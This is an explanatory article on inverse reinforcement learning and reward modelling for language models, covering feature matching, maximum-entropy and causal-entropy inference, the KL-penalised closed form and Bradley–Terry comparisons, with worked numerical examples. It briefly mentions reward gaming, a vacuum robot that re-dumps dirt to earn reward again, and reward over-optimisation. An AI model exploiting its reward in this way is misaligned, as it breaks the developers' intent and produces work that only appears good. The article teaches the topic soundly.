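# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Learning a Reward from Human Demonstrations

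## Background: rewards, demonstrations and three ways to train from human judgement

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from examples of their behaviour. These methods produce a reward function, which gives an action in a situation a number, with higher numbers for better actions. Engineers can then train a robot, a car or a language model to choose actions that score highly. For language models, engineers usually get the reward function by having people score or compare answers that the model wrote, then fitting a function to those judgements. Both methods turn human judgement into a number that a machine can maximise, and most of the differences between them come from the different data they start with.

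### Reinforcement learning on a motorway

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding it for what it does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a driver joining a busy motorway. At each moment the driver faces a situation (textbooks say "state"), which consists of the positions and speeds of the cars nearby, and takes an action, such as braking or accelerating. The next situation depends on the previous one and on the action, and it comes with a reward, which is a single number. The driver's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A careful driver and a reckless one have different policies, even in identical cars on the same slip road.

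Rewards arrive at different times, so the learner needs a way to add them up. The usual one is a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose braking loses the driver 1 point now and leads to a safe merge worth 10 points five steps later. A driver who maximises the total will brake if γ = 0.9, because the merge is then worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 points now, but not if γ = 0.5, because it is then worth only about 0.3. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total, mostly by trying actions and making the ones that led to high totals more probable. The situations, the actions, the rule that leads from one situation to the next, the reward function and the discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

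### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation, so it already fits the definition of a policy. An action can be defined in more than one way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each token (a word or a piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the situation. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model adds "is", the next situation is "The color of the sky is". Unlike on the motorway, the current situation and the action fully determine the next situation. With a discount factor of γ = 1, a correct answer has the same value whether it is 300 or 300,000 tokens long, while any γ below 1 favours the shorter answer.

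Work on human feedback mostly uses a coarser description, in which the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book by Nathan Lambert, describes one prompt and one response as a complete episode. The response does not determine which prompt comes next, and the reward applies to the response as a whole, so there are no later rewards to discount. Researchers call this a bandit problem. It suits a chatbot that answers a single question, but a model that runs commands, reads the results and then runs more is closer to the driver, with a long chain of situations and actions.

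A response drawn from the current policy is an on-policy sample. Developers can generate as many of these as their compute allows, for any prompt, because a language model's environment consists only of text appended to text. A roboticist who wants to know what happens after an unusual action has to build a simulator or risk damaging the robot. The reward function is the only part of the language model's decision process that is not already specified.

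### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

Some tasks supply a reward. A programming exercise may come with unit tests, and a competition mathematics problem with a known answer, so a verifier (an automatic check of correctness) can give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Most of what people ask of a language model has no such check. Sun and van der Schaar mention helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality as properties that are hard to express as a reward.

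Driving shows why a reward is hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi sketch a reward for merging in which an action near the junction earns +1 if it brings the speeds of the two cars closer together and −1 if it drives them further apart. This covers only speed matching, so a car could earn full reward while merging a metre ahead of a lorry. The designer then has to add terms for the gaps in front and behind, and decide how to weight them against each other. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander asks the reader to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Drivers make such trade-offs routinely, but very few of them could write down the weights.

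Rough rewards are often good enough. Arora and Doshi point out that the best policy stays the same under an affine transformation of the reward, such as doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them, so the designer doesn't have to find the right units. The danger is that the designer leaves something out or describes it badly. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, a vacuum-cleaning robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

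It is hard to specify a reward for good writing. A reward for letters of condolence might give points for using the dead person's name, staying under 200 words and avoiding a list of clichés, and a model could earn all of them with a letter too poor to send. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, attributes part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the objective. People can often write a good letter, or pick the better of two, without being able to explain why it is good. Training methods can use either ability.

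### Supervised fine-tuning and the KL penalty

The most direct use of the first ability is to collect good letters and train the model to reproduce them. A demonstration is a situation paired with the action a person took in it, offered as an example of good behaviour, and the person who supplies it is the demonstrator. (Sometimes a stronger model takes the person's place.) A demonstration carries no score. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy π so that the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible:

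$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, s a situation and a the action the demonstrator took. If the model gives a demonstrated reply a probability of 0.01, the logarithm is −4.6, and training that raises the probability to 0.02 raises the logarithm to −3.9. For text, training makes each token of the human reply more likely given the tokens before it. In robotics and control, the same procedure is called behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar's early example is ALVINN, a 1988 driving system whose objective was to mimic human drivers because good driving was so hard to put into a formula.

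This procedure uses no reward function. Its objective favours the demonstrator's action over every alternative, and does not distinguish between a harmless rewording and a serious error.

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. At that stage they usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference policy, and make the policy pay for moving away from it. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the standard objective, which for a prompt x and a response y is

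$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and β sets its weight.

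Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy now gives some response a probability of 0.2. If the reference policy gave it 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69 and the penalty for that response is about 0.07. If the reference policy gave it only 0.0001, the penalty is about 0.76. Modest changes in probability therefore add little penalty, but regularly producing text that the reference policy would almost never have written is worthwhile only if it brings a good deal more reward. The scale of the reward matters here, unlike in the driver example, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

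The KL penalty is used because a learned reward is an approximation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that training can move a model too far from the strong, general model it started from, so that it performs worse outside the conditions it was trained in. This is reward over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or drops. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, but it doesn't correct the reward function.

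### Three ways to use a person's judgement

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how to build a reward for open-ended behaviour with help from a person or another machine. He assumed that the helper is smarter than the system being trained and makes good decisions, and that the trainers can consult it as often as they like. The trainers then have to turn the helper's judgement into a reward that the system maximises by making good decisions too. Christiano knew of three basic approaches, which are easiest to compare on one task. Suppose a customer has written to a shop about a broken kettle, and a language model has to draft the reply.

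In **direct supervision**, the model writes replies and a person scores them or says which of two is better. Training makes the model more likely to write replies that the person rates highly. A training run may produce millions of replies, too many for people to read, so developers fit a supervised reward model to a limited set of scores or comparisons and use it to rate the rest.

In **imitation**, the person writes the reply to the customer, and the model learns to produce similar replies. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning. Another version trains a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the person's replies from the model's, and rewards the model when the discriminator classifies its reply as the person's.

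In **inverse reinforcement learning**, the person again writes the reply. An algorithm then looks for a reward function under which that reply was a good choice. The function might give weight to an apology, a clear offer of a refund and brevity. The inferred reward then scores the model's replies, including ones unlike anything the person wrote.

| Approach | What the person supplies | What engineers fit to it | What the policy learns from |
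|---|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | Scores or comparisons of the policy's actions | A supervised reward model | Scores of its own actions |
| Imitation by supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | The policy itself | The demonstrations |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | An inferred reward | Scores of its own actions |

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of data as imitation and the same training loop as direct supervision. Christiano thought that it also inherited difficulties from both. It is not sharply distinct from imitation, because the discriminator used in some imitation methods is also a learned function that scores the policy's actions. Sun and van der Schaar treat both as ways of matching the distribution of the learner's behaviour to the expert's. In practice, they differ in whether training produces a reward function that engineers can apply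 to a new action or a different policy.

### Where the inverse problem came from

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. Roughly, the problem is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, records of what it could sense, and a model of its surroundings. It is called "inverse" because it goes from behaviour to a reward, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

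Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the full set of reward functions that would make it so. Because this set is large, they also gave three algorithms for choosing one reward function from it, which they tested on small, simple problems. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, for example, which makes any behaviour optimal and so gives no information about the demonstrator's goal.

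Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. The scientific one was to discover what a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) repeat their examples of foraging bees and singing birds. A biologist can record which flowers a bee visits but has to infer how it weighs nectar against distance.

The other use was to teach machines by example, called apprenticeship learning. Copying the expert's policy would be simpler, but Ng and Russell chose to infer the reward because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi attribute the point about transfer to Russell's 1998 paper as well. A small change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward often remains valid. On an icy road, for example, a driver's habits about when to brake are wrong, but the driver still wants to avoid hitting anything.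 In the best-known early success, researchers used recordings of an expert pilot to infer the pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Inverse reinforcement learning has to meet different standards depending on whether the goal is to perform a task or to learn what the demonstrator values. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. That is enough for someone who wants a helicopter to fly, but a biologist who wants to know what a bee values would learn very little from it.

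## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms run the same loop. In Arora and Doshi's description, the algorithm guesses a reward function, finds the best policy for that guess, compares this policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and changes the guess to shrink the difference. Finding the best policy is itself a full reinforcement learning problem, so it takes most of the running time. The algorithms vary in how they measure the difference and in whether they assume the demonstrator always acts optimally.

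### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* needs an unusually complete demonstration, with the demonstrator's action in every possible situation. It also needs the discount factor and the probability of each next situation after each action. It returns a numerical reward for being in each situation.

Let V(s) be the value of situation s, meaning the discounted total reward that the demonstrator can expect from s onwards. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal, no other action in s can lead to next situations with a higher average value. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the demonstrator does there, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That leaves

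$$P_\pi(s)\,V \ \ge\ P_a(s)\,V \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and every action } a$$

Here P_π(s) lists the probabilities of the next situations when the demonstrator acts as observed, and P_a(s) lists them for action a. The values depend on the rewards, because a situation's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows: V = R + γP_πV. Solving this for V and substituting gives a condition on the reward alone:

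$$\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0$$

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward function makes the observed policy optimal if and only if it satisfies all of these inequalities.

Suppose a driver on a two-lane motorway can choose either lane for the next moment and always chooses the right lane. If the driver tried the left lane for one moment, they would then return to the right, so the total reward would change only by that moment's difference in reward. The inequality therefore reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left), whatever the discount factor.

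To choose among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, Ng and Russell looked for one under which the observed action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, summed over all situations. They also preferred small rewards. Together these make a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

$$\max_R\ \sum_s \min_{a\neq\pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ -\ \lambda\sum_s |R(s)|$$

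subject to the inequalities above and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every situation. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the two additions. Without the limit R_max, the rewards could grow for ever, because doubling them doubles the objective. The λ term encourages a sparse reward, with zeros in most situations.

In the two-lane example with R_max = 1 and λ = 1, the programme returns +1 for the right lane and −1 for the left. Any λ below 2 gives the same answer, and any λ above 2 gives zero for both lanes. The driver's behaviour shows only that the right lane is at least as good as the left, and the size of the gap comes from the engineer's choice of R_max and λ.

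The inequalities also require transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. A reward can satisfy the estimated inequalities and still violate the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio proposed a different programme, which finds the smallest reward that satisfies every inequality by a margin. They proved that, given enough data, this reward makes the observed policy optimal under the true probabilities, provided that some reward makes the policy strictly better than every alternative. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the product of the number of situations and the number of actions, but much faster with the number of situations that one action can lead to.

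Recordings of people rarely cover every situation. For this case, Ng and Russell gave a third algorithm that uses a finite set of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) and represents the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. It estimates the value of each policy by averaging over sampled trajectories. The Brown University slides describe the proposal as an important first step that was not very practical or efficient.

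### Matching average feature counts

Abbeel and Ng also used trajectories and a weighted sum of features, but they changed the target. A feature φ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a situation, such as 1 if the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is a list of unknown weights. Each policy then has a list of discounted feature totals:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\ \Big|\ \pi\right]$$

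The expected total reward of a policy is w·μ(π), so the feature totals contain everything about the policy that matters to the reward. If a learner's totals equal the demonstrator's, the learner earns the same reward as the demonstrator under every possible set of weights, including the true one. Approximate matching is nearly as good. When the distance between the two lists is at most ε, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1,

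$$\big|\,w^{*}\!\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^{*}\!\cdot\mu_E\,\big|\ \le\ \|\tilde\mu-\mu_E\|\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

where μ_E is the demonstrator's list, μ̃ is the learner's and w* is the true set of weights. The demonstrator does not have to be optimal, since the guarantee promises only to match the demonstrator's performance.

The algorithm finds such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
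2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, keeping the length of the weight vector to at most 1.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its feature totals, and go back to step 2.

In each round, the algorithm searches for a reward on which the learner still scores lower than the demonstrator, then trains a policy on that reward. This produces a collection of policies. An engineer can test them and pick one, or a computer can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that the average feature totals come within ε of the demonstrator's.

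Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds, and they bounded how many demonstrations it needs. To guarantee performance within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrated trajectories, where k is the number of features. The number of situations does not appear. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, staying within 1 point of the demonstrator, when the largest possible total is 10, takes about 12,000 trajectories by this formula.

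The worst case is far from typical. In a simulated motorway, one of the researchers drove in five styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced each style from its single recording. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible and spent 11.7% of the time in collisions. The learned policy spent 13.3% of the time in collisions, and the algorithm had given them a positive weight of 0.234. For the "nice" style, the weight was −0.077 and collisions almost disappeared. Lane position matched less closely. The nasty demonstrator was in the middle lane 47% of the time, compared with 32% for the learned policy. These weights make sense to people, but Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory provides no guarantees about them.

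### Maximum-entropy inference

Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same feature totals. For example, if two routes to the airport have identical features and the demonstrator's totals fit either one, a learner could match those totals by always taking the first route or always taking the second. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer one over the other. This hardly matters when the goal is to drive to the airport, but it matters when the goal is to predict which route someone will take.

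Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences that the features do not call for. It gives the two airport routes equal probability. When each action has one certain result, the distribution has the form

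$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})$$

where ζ is a trajectory, f_ζ its feature totals and θ the reward weights. Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula is a choice model, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. One extra point of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and five extra points make it about 148 times as likely. A driver's single bad turning contradicts Ng and Russell's inequalities but is only improbable under this model. People's actual mistakes may or may not follow this pattern.

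With a choice model in hand, inferring the reward becomes an ordinary statistical problem: find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For m demonstrated trajectories, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log P(\zeta_i\mid\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$$

where f̃ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. The first term grows when the demonstrated trajectories earn more reward. The second falls when any trajectory earns more, so raising every reward together achieves nothing. Differentiating log Z gives the average features of trajectories drawn from the model, so the gradient is

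$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the features expected under the current reward. If the drivers cover 60% of their miles on motorways and the model's routes only 40%, the weight on motorway miles goes up. If the model makes three left turns per trip and the drivers make two, the weight on left turns goes down. When the likelihood is at its maximum, the demonstrated and expected features match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too. If transitions are deterministic, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so following the gradient will reach the best fit.

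The sum covers every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them all by using an algorithm that works backwards from the end of the trip, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes that can follow each turning. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turning at each junction. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to calculate how often drivers are expected to use each road, which is all that the gradient requires.

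One test of the method used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward used 22 features, including road type, speed, number of lanes and the sharpness of turns. After its weights were fitted, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from the start and destination alone. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%, and a method that looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than all others by a margin achieved 75.3%. These gains are modest but statistically significant. The weights could also be interpreted as seconds of driving, with each extra road segment counting as 1.4 seconds, however short it was.

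A closer alternative applied the exponential rule to each turning separately, so a turning was more likely when the best route beyond it was better. The two models differ when routes share roads. If three routes are equally good and two begin with the same street, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The alternative gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each because of where the roads fork, and it can give different probabilities for the same routes in reverse. On the taxi data, its best version matched 77.7% of the distance, about one percentage point less than the maximum-entropy model.

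### Chance events and causal entropy

Road networks suit this model because a driver's choice of turn determines which road comes next. In a random environment, a trajectory depends partly on the demonstrator's choices and partly on chance. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance events. This is an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

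Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the approximation can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance, using an agent that can take a long, safe path or a risky shortcut. The safe path has a reward of 0, while the shortcut has a reward of 2 if it works and −10 if it fails, with equal chances. The shortcut's average reward is −4, so a sensible demonstrator almost never takes it. The approximation gives the safe path a weight of e⁰ = 1, the successful shortcut 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.7 and the failed shortcut practically nothing. It therefore predicts that the demonstrator will take the shortcut 79% of the time. The exponential gives the good outcome a large weight and the bad one almost none, as if the demonstrator could choose whether the shortcut works.

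The error carries over to the inferred reward. Under this model, a demonstrator who always takes the safe path appears to care little about what the shortcut leads to. The fitting procedure would lower the reward for a successful shortcut, even though the demonstrator was only avoiding the risk of a failed one.

The cause lies in what the method maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, the unpredictability of the demonstrator's choices and the unpredictability of the environment. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy includes only the choices, each one given what the demonstrator could know at that moment:

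$$H=\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the demonstrated features satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. These are nearly the standard planning equations, but V(s) is a softened maximum that gives some credit to every action, not just the best one. Q now takes an ordinary average over random outcomes, before the exponential. The shortcut's value is −4, and the predicted chance of taking it falls to 1.8%. When nothing is random, this method gives the same answer as the earlier one.

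The complete algorithm takes demonstrations, features and the transition probabilities. It alternates between solving these equations with the current weights and updating the weights along the same gradient as before, and it returns a reward function and a policy.

A reward written as a weighted sum of features can depend only on what those features describe. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network, which can learn its own features from the raw description of a situation. The gradient is still the difference between an average over the demonstrations and an average over the current policy's trajectories. Each trajectory now contributes the direction of change in the network's parameters that would raise its reward, instead of its feature totals. Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification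 from feature matching no longer holds for such a network, although the method still appears to work well in practice.

### The closed form for language models

When a whole response counts as one action, nothing random follows it, so the planning equations are no longer needed. But when rewards are equal, the maximum-entropy model gives every string of tokens the same probability, and nearly all strings are gibberish. The reference policy is a better starting point because it already puts most of its probability on sensible text.

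The KL-penalised objective from the previous section builds this in. For a reward r, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt as

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first part does not depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore π_r, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A large β keeps this policy close to the reference, and lowering β concentrates it on the responses with the highest rewards.

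Developers normally use this formula to derive a policy from a reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to infer a reward from demonstrations, treating it as a model of how the demonstrator chooses. The paper connects the formula to research on human choice, where it describes someone who maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default habit. The penalty can represent a limited capacity to process information. Inference then means finding the reward that makes the demonstrated responses most probable under π_r. If the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, the formula reduces to the maximum-entropy model.

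Taking logarithms turns the formula into an equation for the reward. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right]$$

Behaviour on a single prompt therefore fixes only the gaps between rewards.

### A worked example with three responses

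Suppose there are only three possible replies to the customer with the broken kettle. Reply A apologises and offers a refund, reply B only apologises, and reply C does neither. The demonstrator sends A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Let β = 1 and let the reference policy be uniform, so that each reply has probability one third.

The reference probabilities cancel, so each reward gap is the natural log of a probability ratio. A is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely as B, so its reward is higher by ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. B is twice as likely as C, so its reward is higher by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If C has a reward of 0, B has 0.69 and A has 1.95. The rewards would fit equally well if 10 were added to all three.

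A training run reaches these numbers gradually. Begin with a reward of 0 for every reply, which makes the policy uniform. With a separate reward for each reply, the gradient is the demonstrator's probability minus the policy's:

- for A, 0.70 − 0.333 = +0.367
- for B, 0.20 − 0.333 = −0.133
- for C, 0.10 − 0.333 = −0.233

With a step size of 1, these numbers become the new rewards. Exponentiating them gives 1.443, 0.875 and 0.792, and dividing each by their sum gives the new policy. The next step compares the demonstrator's behaviour with this policy, so the corrections get smaller as the policy gets closer to that behaviour.

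| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Policy's probabilities for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| After one step | 0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 | 46.4%, 28.1%, 25.5% |
| After two steps | 0.603 | −0.215 | −0.388 | 55.2%, 24.4%, 20.5% |
| Limit | 1.066 | −0.187 | −0.880 | 70%, 20%, 10% |

The first step lowers B's reward, even though the demonstrator sometimes sends B, because the policy was sending it more often than the demonstrator did. With further steps, the gaps approach the calculated values of 1.25 and 0.69.

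The inferred rewards depend on the assumed β and reference policy. With β = 2, the same behaviour implies reward gaps twice as large, because a demonstrator who responds more weakly to reward would need a larger difference to favour A as often. If the reference policy gave A 50% and the others 25% each, the gap between A and B would shrink from 1.25 to 0.56, because the reference policy would account for part of A's popularity.

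So far the reward is only a list of three numbers, so it needs features to score a new reply. If the features are an apology and a refund, the best-fitting weights are 0.69 and 1.25, which reproduce all three rewards. A fourth reply, D, which offers a refund without apologising, then scores 1.25. This is higher than B's score, even though the demonstrator never sent a reply like D.

That score holds only if D was not an option. Zeng and colleagues point out that the choice model assumes a complete list of available actions. If the demonstrator could have sent D and never did, D belongs in the second half of the gradient, among the replies the policy sends too often. Training would then lower the weight on refunds and raise the weight on apologies, which distinguish A from D.

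Real text has too many possible responses to list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3, there are over 16 billion responses of just two tokens. No computer can calculate Z(x) by summing over every possible reply to a customer, so training has to estimate the second half of the gradient from samples. Each round of training updates the policy using the current reward and samples some replies from it. It then adjusts the reward function to score the demonstrator's replies higher and the policy's replies lower.

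## How this differs from training a reward model on scored outputs

Training a supervised reward model also raises the scores of some outputs and lowers the scores of others, but unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, a person has read all of those outputs.

### Fitting a reward to scores or comparisons

Developers usually start with a supervised fine-tuned model, sample several replies to each prompt, and ask people to judge them. Zeng and colleagues describe two widely used datasets of such judgements. In Anthropic's HH dataset, people marked which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. In UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four replies each, GPT-4, rather than people, judged the replies.

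If the judges give scores, fitting the reward is ordinary regression. Let u be the score a person gave to response y. Training then minimises the average squared error:

$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-u)^2\big]$$

This works only if people use the scale in the same way, and one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score. Most developers therefore ask which of two replies is better, and fit the answers with the Bradley–Terry model:

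$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here y_w is the reply that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost. With equal rewards, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 raises the better reply's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The formula holds exactly if the judge perceives each reply's reward with a random error from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, and picks the reply whose reward seems higher.

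Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each comparison pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gave to that ranking. The push is 0.5 for a pair with equal rewards but only 0.05 for a pair the model already correctly separates by 3 points, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly or only barely correctly. As with demonstrations, the loss depends only on differences in reward.

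### The two likelihoods side by side

Zeng and colleagues treat both kinds of data as records of human choice, which makes the formulas easy to compare. The probability of a comparison, written out in full, is

$$\frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w)+\exp r(x,y_l)}$$

and the probability of a demonstration is

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}$$

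The denominator of the comparison formula has two terms, one for each reply that a person has read. The denominator for a demonstration has a term for every reply the demonstrator could have written. Nobody has labelled these replies, and there are far too many to list.

As in maximum-entropy inference, differentiating the logarithm of the probability turns the sum into an average:

$$\nabla\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

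Training can estimate this average from a sample, and replies that π_r almost never produces hardly affect it. The sample must come from π_r, the best policy for the current reward, so the policy must change whenever the reward does. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, sample from the current, partly trained policy instead, because finding the best one each time would take too much computation. Once people have compared replies, fitting a reward to their judgements requires no policy.

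The two formulas coincide when only two replies exist, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The sum then has two terms, and the probability of sending y_w equals the probability that y_w wins a comparison. In this sense, Zeng and colleagues call reward modelling from comparisons a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. If the reference policy already makes one reply more likely, the demonstration formula attributes part of that reply's popularity to the reference policy, while the Bradley–Terry formula attributes every win to reward.

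In the broken kettle example, the demonstrator sent A (an apology and a refund) 70% of the time, B (only an apology) 20% and C (neither) 10%, which put B's reward above C's by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose that other people compare B and C and prefer B two-thirds of the time. Setting σ(gap) = 2/3 gives a gap of ln 2 again. But these comparisons don't include A, so the fit would be equally good whether A's reward were 100 or −100.

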